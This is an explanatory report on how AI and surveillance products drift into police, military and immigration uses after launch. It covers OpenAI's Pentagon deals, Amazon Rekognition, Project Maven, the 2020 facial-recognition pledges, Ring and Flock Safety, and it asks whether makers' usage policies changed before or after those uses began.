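# How the uses of AI products drift after launch, and whether usage policies follow

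## What an intended use is, and what it means for use to drift

Companies release AI products with a stated purpose and, in most cases, a usage policy (also called an acceptable use policy), which is the maker's published rules on what customers may and may not do. People then find other uses for the products. Some products have gained police, military or monitoring uses that the maker did not mention at launch or that its rules forbade. Use drift is a lasting change in what people do with a product, away from the purpose its maker stated at launch.

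For example, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, listed "military and warfare" as forbidden in its 2023 usage policy but deleted those words in January 2024, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). In February 2026 the company agreed to supply models to the US military for classified work, on terms set out in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported that by May the Pentagon had signed up seven companies, including OpenAI, for its classified networks.

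The start and end of that story are easy to establish, but it is harder to tell whether the rule or the use changed first. If OpenAI changed its rule before any soldier used the product, the rule had been preventing some military use. But OpenAI was only updating the rule to match existing use if soldiers were already using the product.

### Where makers state a purpose

An intended use is the purpose a maker states for its product. Makers state it in several places, for different readers. Launch posts and advertising address the public and tend to be general. Documentation is for whoever installs the product. A usage policy defines intended use mostly by exclusion. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) consists largely of things customers may not do, from real-money gambling to weapons development. A contract covers one customer and can widen or narrow the intended use stated elsewhere. The Pentagon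 has pressed AI companies for an "all lawful purposes" clause, which would let it use a product for anything the law allows. Companies may answer with a red line, a use they say they will not support for any customer.

Technical safeguards determine what the product does on a given day, though they are not statements of intended use. Makers train models to refuse some requests, run misuse classifiers (programs that scan requests or answers for signs of forbidden use) and choose whose machines the model runs on. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* (July 2026) treats contract limits, specifications of model behaviour and oversight of the customer as separate layers that a sensitive partnership may need together. People can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the maker's involvement, so the maker gives up most of that control and has little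 left but the written terms.

These layers can conflict. When ChatGPT came to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon programme that offers chatbots to military staff, the Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful uses". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians get, with its standard guardrails. A soldier could therefore make a request that the contract permits but the model refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes documents in which the Department of Defense asked OpenAI for a special version with "minimal refusal rates".

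A contract can also differ from the published policy. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), in force when the company signed the classified contract, forbade automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including national security. The contract bars the system from taking over such decisions only where law or Department policy already requires human approval. Outsiders can usually read the policy but not the contract, so anyone who studies policies alone will overestimate how strictly a favoured customer is restricted.

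### Function creep

Scholars of surveillance and technology law called this kind of change "function creep" long before chatbots. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes a clear example in the United States, where prescription drug monitoring databases began as tools for the doctors who write prescriptions. State laws later opened the same data to the police, and in many jurisdictions the databases now serve as criminal-investigation databases.

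The legal scholar Koops (2021) observed in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept. Koops defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it could do. A digital-ethics glossary entry, *function creep*, illustrates the difference with a hammer, which can crush a skull although its function is to hit nails. A change is "transformative" when it is a change in kind, as when detectives start searching a prescription database for suspects. Adding more pharmacies to the database would only make it larger.

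"Imperceptibly" qualifies "transformative", so the individual steps may be public even though people fail to notice that they add up to a different system. Koops describes this as an apparently linear change that is really non-linear. Other writers define function creep more narrowly. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), for example, describes it as expansion without an explicit decision, which fits the prescription databases badly because legislators wrote police access into law. OpenAI's deletion of January 2024 was imperceptible in the everyday sense too. According to Palazzolo in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, it went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept found it.

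The word "therewith" indicates that the change is contestable because nobody acknowledged it as a transformation, and so nobody argued about whether to make it. In an earlier abstract of the same paper, Koops distinguishes creep from innovation on this basis, writing that creep causes concern partly because the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative". To call a change function creep is to demand a debate about it, but the change may still turn out to be a good one.

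Kornweitz challenges this account most directly in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, arguing that makers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is how these systems normally work, and treating it as an exception credits designers with control they never had. Whoever has the power to define the purpose also decides what counts as a deviation. In *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?"), de Vries (2011) had reached a similar view from public administration, that policy instruments tend to end up serving purposes nobody intended when they were made because of how policy develops.

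Both are probably right that such changes are common, but a common change can still deserve a debate. Kornweitz asks who defines the purpose. For commercial products, a workable answer is the maker, who stated it in a dated document. The definition of use drift takes that text as its baseline and drops two of Koops's conditions, so a change that everyone noticed and welcomed still counts. Anything vague or self-serving in the maker's text therefore becomes part of the baseline.

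Some changes fit neither term. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Markus Naarttijärvi describes surveillance powers that keep their purpose while their safeguards weaken. In 2008 Sweden let its signals-intelligence agency collect from fibre-optic cables but kept the police from directing the collection. The police gained that power in 2013, on condition that they receive nothing about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 the government removed the condition, and a rule against using the material in investigations replaced it. A military customer that asks for an AI model to refuse fewer requests is seeking a similar change, which it can get without any new use being written down.

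### Dual use, misuse and ordinary growth

Dual use is a technology's capacity to serve both civilian and military or security ends. Drift requires that somebody actually use the technology differently. The two are hard to tell apart when the capacity alone does damage, as in a case Kornweitz recounts. The World Food Programme, the United Nations food agency, keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. When it announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis and defence firm, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, which might suspect them of feeding data to American agencies. According to the World Food Programme, Palantir had no access to the database. Kornweitz reads this as creep without a change in the system. It fits better under dual use, because the danger was real even though no new use had begun.

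Misuse is use that breaks the maker's rules while those rules stand. It is harder to identify when the product comes through a reseller, a company that supplies another firm's model under its own terms. In October 2023, a Microsoft employee gave a presentation at a Defense Department training seminar that listed "common" federal uses of OpenAI's tools. One was using the image generator DALL-E to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow and direct a fight. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) notes that OpenAI's policies at the time would seemingly have prohibited this. Microsoft replied that a Pentagon purchase through Microsoft would fall under Microsoft's policies. Whether the same pictures broke the rules would therefore have depended on which company the Pentagon bought from.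 Microsoft said the work had not begun, and OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch, so there was no misuse. Had the work gone ahead through Microsoft, the use would have drifted from OpenAI's stated purpose without breaching the terms that applied.

Growth means more customers using a product for what it was already meant to do. An officer drafting a memo with ChatGPT on GenAI.mil looks like growth, because office workers everywhere use ChatGPT that way. The Intercept had already found signs in January 2024 that military staff were using custom ChatGPT bots to speed up paperwork. Whether that is drift depends on how the maker worded its original policy. An army's paperwork arguably falls under a ban on "military and warfare", which covers a sector, but not under a ban on harming people, which covers an effect. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it "was not clear" whether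 defence cybersecurity projects would have counted as "military" under the company's older wording. When a maker replaces a sector ban with a harm ban, some uses that were drift therefore become growth, even though customers are doing the same things as before.

### Whether a general-purpose model has a use to drift from

A chatbot answers questions about nearly anything, so it would seem to have no particular purpose to drift from. Albergotti calls these models "the most general-purpose software ever built" and doubts that any maker could rule out misuse. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* goes further in discussing AI agents, systems that pursue goals with some independence. It argues that software routinely acquires functions through use, and that the designer's intention is only an agent's starting point.

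*Needs of the mind* reports a proposal by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp to separate a thing's design function, which is what its designer intends it to do, from its etiological function, which comes from its history. If history alone determines function, a new use that lasts long enough becomes the product's function, which leaves no baseline for measuring drift. That is a good reason to measure drift from the intended use at launch.

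Regulators have had to work out in practice how to identify a product's purpose. The European Union's AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) complains that the Act's concept of foreseeable misuse leaves open whose intention counts and whether anyone must state it in advance. The definition seems to answer the first question by naming the provider, but it leaves the second open.

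American rules for medical devices rely less on the maker's account. Under eCFR's *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses*, regulators look for "objective intent", which they may infer from a product's labels, advertising, design, or the circumstances of its distribution. Under the text reproduced in King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations*, a firm does not intend an unapproved use of an approved drug merely because it knows that doctors prescribe it that way. Neither rule governs chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to them. Military work would not become an intended use merely because OpenAI knew that soldiers wrote memos with ChatGPT, but it would become one through a contract for classified systems, with security-cleared OpenAI engineers sent to help.

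A general-purpose model therefore does have an intended use, although its maker says little about what the model is for and defines that use mainly through the fairly definite exclusions in the usage policy. The use of such a model drifts when it crosses an exclusion that stood at launch. If the maker neither named nor excluded a use, its later adoption counts as growth, even if many people dislike it. An awkward consequence of this definition is that a company that excluded nothing can hardly drift, while the companies that started with the strictest rules may show the most drift.

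### The orders of events

Five sequences cover the ways in which a use and a rule can move.

- Use first: the new use begins and the maker changes its policy afterwards.
- Rule first: the maker loosens its policy and the use follows. Police access to prescription databases came about this way, by statute.
- Exception: the maker grants a government exception, a permission for selected public agencies to do what the general policy forbids, while the public text stands. OpenAI's 2026 policy openly provides for case-by-case exceptions of this type.
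- Silent change: the use changes and no text does. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* describes a relative of this, in which a system keeps its official role and shifts its orientation within it.
- Tightening: the maker narrows its rules in response to a use, or to alarm about one.

A single product can go through several of these in turn. Telling them apart requires the launch text, the date of the first actual use, the date each version of the policy took effect, and the date and terms of any exception or contract.

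A policy's announcement date can differ from the date it takes effect. OpenAI announced its latest revision on 21 October 2026 and put it into effect on 20 November, so a use that began in early November began under the old rules. The company's changelog is also a poor guide to what changed. The entry for 10 January 2024 records an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" but doesn't mention the military, so finding out what was removed requires a saved copy of the earlier page.

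Dates of use are harder to establish, because a pitch, a contract, a deployment and a first use are separate events and outsiders often learn of only one. Microsoft's DALL-E presentation dates from October 2023. It became public in April 2024, after the journalist Jack Poulson found the files on a consultancy's website, and it was evidence only of an offer. The Pentagon's request for a model that seldom refuses became public in September 2026 because The Intercept had sued for the records.

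Delays of this kind make a use appear to start later than it did. Suppose an agency starts using a model in March, the maker loosens its policy in June, and a newspaper reports the use in September. Anyone who dates the use by the newspaper report will wrongly conclude that the policy changed first. Contract announcements can make a use appear to start too early, because an agency may sign months before anyone there uses the model. When the only date available is the date of publication, we can conclude only that the use began by then.

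## Image recognition for police and armies, and the company pledges of 2018 to 2020

Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft all offered image-analysis software to police or military customers in the 2010s before publicly promising, between 2018 and 2020, to limit that business. The promises differed a good deal in what they covered and how well they lasted.

### Amazon Rekognition

Amazon announced Rekognition on 30 November 2016 (Fortune, 2016). A customer sends a picture to Amazon's servers, and the service returns labels for the objects in it and the position of any faces. It can also compare a face with a collection of faces the customer has stored. All Things Distributed (2016), the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, presented the service as a tool for "all app developers". Jeff Barr of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, demonstrated it on a photograph of a dog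 in the launch post, *Amazon Rekognition*.

Barr's suggested uses for Rekognition already included "visual surveillance, inspecting photos for objects or people of interest or concern", alongside photo tagging, badge checks and billboards that collect demographic data about viewers. Barr didn't mention the police, but a police force that bought the service to look for suspects was doing something close to what Amazon had proposed. The best-known police use of a general image service is therefore at most a weak case of use drift.

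Police were also very early users. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had been discussing for about a week how to search its mugshots automatically when Amazon announced Rekognition, and it adopted the product in December 2016. Chris Adzima, the analyst who set it up, gave this account in Government Technology's *Washington County, Ore., Adds Facial Recognition to Suite of Investigative Tools* (2017). The database held about 300,000 images of about 200,000 people, and detectives used it in cases ranging from murder to package theft. Adzima later said of Amazon's staff that "They didn't really have a firm idea of any type of use cases", a remark that Biometric Update repeated.

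The sheriff's own use then widened. In 2017 Adzima said that the office searched only for people caught on camera committing a crime. Biometric Update later reported that the office had also searched using sketches of suspects and photographs of dead bodies. This is function creep in the older sense, since the sheriff's purpose widened, not Amazon's.

Adzima had described Washington County's use to the press and in a guest post on an Amazon blog in 2017. It became a national controversy on 22 May 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published emails and marketing material obtained through public-records requests. Meyer (2018), in *Amazon and Google Are Cultivating Quiet Ties With Police and Military*, reported that the ACLU and 40 other groups demanded that Amazon stop supplying governments. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial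 Recognition Technology*, Amazon described law enforcement as a "common use case" in its marketing. Amazon had promised the city of Orlando free consulting for a system that searched live camera footage for "people of interest". It also had Washington County sign a non-disclosure agreement, which the county then cited to withhold records from the ACLU.

A maker's website is a poor record of what its customers may do. According to the ACLU, Amazon had recommended Rekognition for identifying people in police body camera footage. After the ACLU complained, Amazon removed the recommendation from its site but did not change its policies, so police could still use Rekognition for this purpose.

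### The test on members of Congress

The ACLU then tested Rekognition, as Snow (2018) reports in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the product and searched them against photographs of every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test, which cost $12.33, wrongly matched 28 members with people the police had arrested.

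People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. That is roughly one false match for every ten members of colour and one for every 25 other members, though 28 cases are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

Amazon objected to the match threshold used in the test. Rekognition scores how alike two faces are, and the customer chooses the score above which a pair counts as a match. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), an Amazon spokesperson called the default of 80% acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but said that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, put the figure at 99% in a blog post (Wood, 2018, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*). According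 to CCTV User Group, Wood also reported that a rerun of the test with 850,000 faces and a 99% threshold produced no false matches.

The rerun is decent evidence that a careful user could avoid the errors, but Amazon's showcase police customer was not using the product that way. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," the Washington County sheriff's office told the news site Gizmodo, in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Its system returned the five most similar faces however weak the resemblance, so a search for a suspect whose photograph was not in the database would still have returned five names, all wrong. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, noted in its analysis *About-Face* that Amazon had helped design this arrangement. Amazon first defended it,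 saying that people reviewed every lead, and then published guidelines that returned to the 99% threshold.

All of this was advice, because the customer controlled the setting. Amazon moved closer to a rule in early 2020. It later told its shareholders that it had changed its legal terms at that time to require police who used Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose their use of it publicly.

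### The moratorium and the FBI

A few months later, Amazon appeared to stop police use altogether. On 10 June 2020, during the nationwide protests over police violence, it announced a "one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". It exempted organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. On 18 May 2021, it extended the pause indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021).

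In its 2022 proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, Amazon described the same moratorium more narrowly, as covering police departments' use of the face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations. Under that wording, police could still use Rekognition's other functions, and an agency that was not a "police department" might fall outside the ban.

In January 2024, for example, FedScoop found an FBI project named "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr" in the Justice Department's public inventory of its AI systems, listed at the "initiation" stage. FedScoop asked whether the project gave the FBI access to facial recognition, and neither Amazon nor the department would clarify. According to Computer Weekly, Amazon said the project did not breach the moratorium. That may well be right under the moratorium's narrow wording, but a reader of the 2020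 announcement would hardly have expected the FBI to become a customer. If the project does include face comparison, Amazon's defence depends on the FBI not being a police department.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. The software was meant to find and label objects such as vehicles so that people could review them. Google joined that year and supplied tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software. The TensorFlow licence allows use in any field, so the military's use did not violate it. Google said the work was for "non-offensive uses only".

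In March 2018, Gizmodo revealed Google's part in the project. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, cite internal emails leaked that year as evidence of deliberate efforts to hide the company's role. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that the company would never build "warfare technology". In early June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

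Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. In them, Google said it would not pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly ...", or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm and those that contravene international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

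The employees had asked Google to ban work for a whole sector, but Google banned technology based on its role in causing injury. The principal purpose of software that picks out vehicles in drone video is arguably to analyse images, even if a commander then uses the result to choose a target. Whether the software "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions lie in between. The rule that Google wrote because of Maven therefore did not clearly forbid Maven. Google's part in the project ended because of its separate decision about the contract.

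Maven carried on with other contractors and was still in use in 2026. Google withdrew its weapons exclusion in February 2025.

### IBM and Microsoft

IBM made its announcement on 8 June 2020. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* noted that this was two days before Amazon's. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software, and that it opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The Intercept had reported in 2018 that IBM, with access to New York police footage, developed video-search software that could search for people by skin colour.

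Whether IBM kept its pledge depends largely on what "general purpose" means. In August 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that would offer face matching to police and immigration officials. IBM replied that the platform was not a general-purpose product and could not take in video, which it would need to pick a face out of a crowd. On that reading IBM kept its word, since matching a photograph against a police database is a specific purpose. But the Washington County sheriff used Rekognition in the same way, and the campaigners of 2020 wanted to stop that sort of use.

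Microsoft followed on 11 June 2020, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Smith had no plans to sell it to them until there was a national law. A year earlier, Smith had said that Microsoft had refused to supply a Californian police agency that wanted to scan the faces of people its officers stopped, but had agreed to supply a prison.

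Smith's pledge for Microsoft named police departments but did not mention federal agencies. Later that June, the ACLU published emails in which Microsoft staff had tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency, between 2017 and 2019.

The promise did become a usage policy, within its limits. Microsoft's documentation for Azure, its cloud service, barred US police departments and customers acting for them from using the facial recognition features. In May 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms for its Azure OpenAI service, through which it resells OpenAI's models. Some general-purpose models could interpret photographs by then, so police could have used them to get around a ban that covered only the dedicated face product. Microsoft also barred police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile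 cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft's change extended the ban to another product, whereas Amazon's 2021 extension had only lengthened its pause.

### From research papers to surveillance patents

A product's purpose may take shape before its launch post. Rekognition and Maven both came out of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and research in that field is much older than either product. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how far that research leads to surveillance. *Nature* published the finished study in 2025.

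They took the papers from the field's leading conference, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, for the years 1990 to 2020 and linked them to the patents that cite them. The collection contained more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, and they studied it in two ways. One was a close reading of 100 randomly chosen papers, spread over the years from 2010, each paired with a patent that cited it. Six people from different disciplines read the documents line by line and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each technology targeted. Half of the documents were coded by more than one reader, and the readers settled differences by discussion.

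| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, streets and offices | 18% | 16% |
| Other socially revealing data | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified ("images", "objects") | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents. These totals match the figures the publisher gave for the Nature version in Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). Bodies and body parts alone account for 71% of papers and 65% of patents.

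To measure the trend, Kalluri and colleagues searched all the patents by computer for words they took to indicate surveillance. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% for 1990s papers to 79% for 2010s papers. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold. Most of that rise comes from the growth of patenting, because the number of papers cited by any patent grew about three and a half times. The rest comes from the higher share cited by surveillance patents.

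The close reading is careful but covers a small sample. The computer search is cruder, because it counts a patent as surveillance if it contains a single word from a list. In the 2023 preprint, that list includes "hand", "man", "office", "street", "purchase" and "recommend". Kalluri and colleagues checked ten patents for each word and dropped misleading words such as "store", but a patent for a game that players control with hand gestures would still count, as would one for shopping recommendations. They define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people, and the game fits that definition. The 79% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often inventions that draw on this research deal with people, but a poor one of how many a police force would want.

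A patent may also never lead to a product, and it may cite a paper only as background. The study therefore establishes a common path from research towards surveillance, but not how often research ends up in a surveillance product.

Intent is even harder to establish. Kalluri and colleagues argue that because they relied on what authors wrote about their own work, the uses they found were "intentionally indicated and fully anticipated". This is fair for a patent that names border patrol as an application, but much less so for a paper on detecting pedestrians, whose authors may have been thinking of cars. The researchers also found papers that never mentioned people but led to patents for monitoring them, and in those cases the purpose may have come from the later inventor. In their most telling examples, one paper defined "objects" to include human body parts, and another claimed to classify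 objects but listed "person" among the classes in tiny type in a figure. Kalluri and colleagues call this obfuscation, but it could equally reflect the field's habit of treating a person as one more thing to detect, and it is impossible to tell which from the texts alone.

Garcia and Katirai examined the same problem through conference sponsorship. They found documented military or surveillance ties for 44% of the 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. About 30% of the sponsors with such ties did not disclose them publicly. The 44% figure counts sponsors, not products, and includes conglomerates with many other activities as well as specialist suppliers. It is still useful to a researcher who wonders where a method might end up, because conference papers have no usage policy and readers don't have to sign a contract.

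### What the pledges left open

The companies made each pledge in response to a scandal at the time. Google's 2018 pledge dealt with weapons and covered police work only through its clause on surveillance. The three pledges of 2020 covered police but not armies. Google could therefore have kept its pledge while selling image analysis to a police force, and the companies that made the 2020 pledges could have kept theirs while selling face recognition to armies.

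The pledges also differed in where they applied. Microsoft's covered the United States, while IBM's British contract fell outside its pledge because of the type of product. Amazon's executives say their moratorium applies worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Charles Forrest, a former employee, has disputed this in a British lawsuit. He alleges that Amazon sold Rekognition's biometric services to UK police, which Amazon denies.

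Forrest's claim and Amazon's denial are both hard for an outsider to assess. Each company wrote its own pledge, decided what it meant and could end it at any time. None appointed anyone outside the company to check whether it was keeping the pledge.

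## Home cameras, plate readers and games that acquired police or military uses

Amazon sold Rekognition to organisations that wanted to search images. Ring's doorbell cameras, Flock Safety's number-plate readers and Niantic's games went first to households, residents' associations and players, who wanted them for narrower purposes. Axon sold its body cameras to the police from the start, but promised in 2019 to leave face recognition out of them. Ring, Flock, Niantic and Axon already had the cameras or data in place when the new use arose, so each needed only to change its software or let someone else search the data.

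### Ring

Ring, which Amazon owns, makes video doorbells and other home cameras. Owners can post footage in its Neighbors app, which launched in 2017. Seven years later, Kuhn (2024), who ran the app, wrote in *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post* that Ring had launched it "to help connect communities". The same post announced that Neighbors would start to accept material "beyond just crime and safety", so crime had been a large part of the app's purpose before then. Police interest in the app is therefore not surprising, but how officers could get the footage changed over the years.

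At first, police forces that had partnered with Ring could ask users for video in private messages. The ABA Journal reported that hundreds of forces had such partnerships. From 7 June 2021, they had to ask in public posts called Requests for Assistance, as TechRadar's *Ring removes the most controversial feature from its Neighbors app* (2021) describes. Ring withdrew that tool in January 2024. GeekWire's *Ring ends feature that let police ask users for videos* reported that Ring gave no reason and that police would now need a warrant unless they could show an emergency.

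The tool was gone for less than two years. Ring announced a partnership with Axon in April 2025 and began to introduce "Community Requests" in the United States that September (Ring, 2025). An investigator marks the place of an incident in Axon's software, and a request for video appears in the Neighbors feed. Anything that owners choose to share goes straight to Axon Evidence, a system for managing police evidence, according to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*. For owners, this is much like the tool that Ring withdrew, since the request is public and they can ignore it. The main change is that another company now handles the evidence.

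Ring announced a similar link with Flock in October 2025 but cancelled it on 12 February 2026, before it launched. Ring (2026) said that the work would take more time and resources than expected, and that Flock had never received any customer's video. The stated reason may be true, but the cancellation came four days after a Super Bowl advertisement that caused an outcry over another Ring feature.

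The advertisement was for Search Party, a feature that looks for lost dogs. Ring had launched it in October 2025 and switched it on by default, according to 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand Search Party Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. When somebody posts about a missing dog, participating outdoor cameras nearby search for a match. If a camera finds one, the camera's owner gets an alert and can choose whether to share the video. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the feature had found 99 dogs in 90 days, as quoted in PetaPixel's *People Are Freaked Out by the Ring Doorbell Camera Super Bowl Ad* (2026).

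Critics asked what else the cameras could look for. The EFF, a digital-rights group, noted that Ring already sold a face-recognition feature, Familiar Faces, which compares people on camera with saved faces. A company that can search a whole street's cameras for a dog and can also recognise faces has most of what it needs to search the street for a person. A Ring spokesperson told Futurism that Search Party did what neighbours "have done for generations" and that owners decide case by case whether to share. Owners do decide whether to share, but the search happens before that decision, and an owner who has never changed the settings has not chosen whether to allow it.

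Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, had also told staff about larger plans. In an email from early October 2025 that 404 Media obtained, he wrote that Search Party came "first for finding dogs". In the longer extract published in Salon (2026), he looks forward to a time when Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods". The email is good evidence of ambition, but it doesn't show that Ring has built a search for people. It also shows a weakness in using launch material as the baseline for use drift, because if Ring did add such a search, it would count as drift from the publicly stated purpose even though it followed the one Siminoff had given employees.

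Hale (2026) reported in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* that Familiar Faces has led to a class action. The complaint is that the feature can store the facial data of anyone who comes into view. Visitors usually have not agreed to this, even if the homeowner has.

Ring's most recent change reduces what the company can give the police. In August 2026 it began to encrypt footage by default with keys that change every five minutes, according to TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026). Ring keeps the keys for 24 hours, after which only the owner has them, according to *Ring = ICE* by Fight for the Future. The campaign group has long opposed Ring but called the change a victory. The encryption should limit police demands to Ring for older footage, but it doesn't affect video that owners send to the police themselves.

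### Flock Safety

Flock introduced itself on 22 August 2017 as "Wireless security for neighborhoods" (Product Hunt, *Flock Safety*, 2017). Its cameras photograph passing cars and read their number plates. *This surveillance startup wants to put cameras in your neighborhood* (2019), a newspaper profile that Flock republished, said police could use the records as evidence "when a crime occurs in the area". In its example, after a lawnmower was stolen near Atlanta, Flock looked for a truck that had left the neighbourhood at about the right time and gave its plate number to the police.

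Flock's first customers were residents' associations, which still made up more than 40% of its business after four years, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). But Flock always meant the police to benefit. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in remarks quoted by the ACLU that "we view the police department as our actual end-user", even where a neighbourhood or a shopping centre paid for the camera. The drift is therefore in how far a search can reach and what officers search for, not in police use itself.

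On 19 August 2020, Flock Safety (2020) launched TALON, a network that made the wider searches possible by letting police agree to share access to their plate readers with other forces in their state or across more than 700 cities. Existing customers paid nothing extra and needed no new cameras. Flock advertised TALON as "ethically-designed". Motherboard, which obtained internal emails from nearly 20 police departments, found that Flock had introduced it "with very little fanfare".

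The later version, National Lookup, grew because a police force that wants to search nationally must open its own cameras to everyone else in the scheme. By default, only the customer who pays for a camera can search its data, as Wyden (2025), a US senator who questioned the company, explained in a letter to Langley. By August 2025, 75% of Flock's police customers had joined. A force may join to trace a car that has left the state, but it also lets distant forces search its residents' movements for reasons of their own.

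Some of those reasons had little to do with neighbourhood crime. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus, based on search logs that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local officers. The same month, a sheriff's officer in Texas searched cameras in several states and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female", according to a letter to Flock from members of Congress Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025). Records in 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* show that the state's wildlife police also ran immigration searches.

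Flock also gave some federal agencies direct access. In a fact sheet published by the city of Westfield, Flock Safety had said that "we do not work with federal government agencies for immigration enforcement purposes". But in 2025 it ran pilots with Customs and Border Protection, which made about 200 searches, and Homeland Security Investigations, which made about 175. In Langley (2025), *Ensuring Local Compliance*, the chief executive said that the pilots were meant to fight human trafficking and fentanyl, and admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. If the agencies kept to those subjects, the statement in the fact sheet could be literally true. But Flock had also told its police customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security at all. It blamed "internal miscommunication" when it corrected that claim with Wyden's office.

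An audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had violated state law by letting the border agency search Illinois drivers' data, according to The Record's *License-plate reader company pauses work with federal agencies after backlash*.

Using Flock to follow a former partner is different, because it is misuse that no policy ever permitted. Gioino reports that the Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, many of them over current or former partners. In August 2026, police in Florida arrested an officer accused of looking up an estranged wife's car more than 700 times. The alleged searches went on for 21 months, which suggests weak oversight of the system.

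### The limits Flock added

Flock introduced most of its restrictions after new state laws, press reports or official inquiries. The earlier entries below come from a copy of Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE*, and the later ones come from Langley's posts.

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Police must formally acknowledge Illinois's legal standards |
| March 2025 | Flock turns off National Lookup for Californian agencies |
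| June 2025 | Flock blocks searches in some states when the stated reason mentions immigration or reproductive health |
| August 2025 | Flock pauses federal pilots and keeps federal users out of statewide and national searches |
| August 2026 | Flock recommends keeping data for seven days instead of 30 and lets cities choose which offences outsiders may search for |
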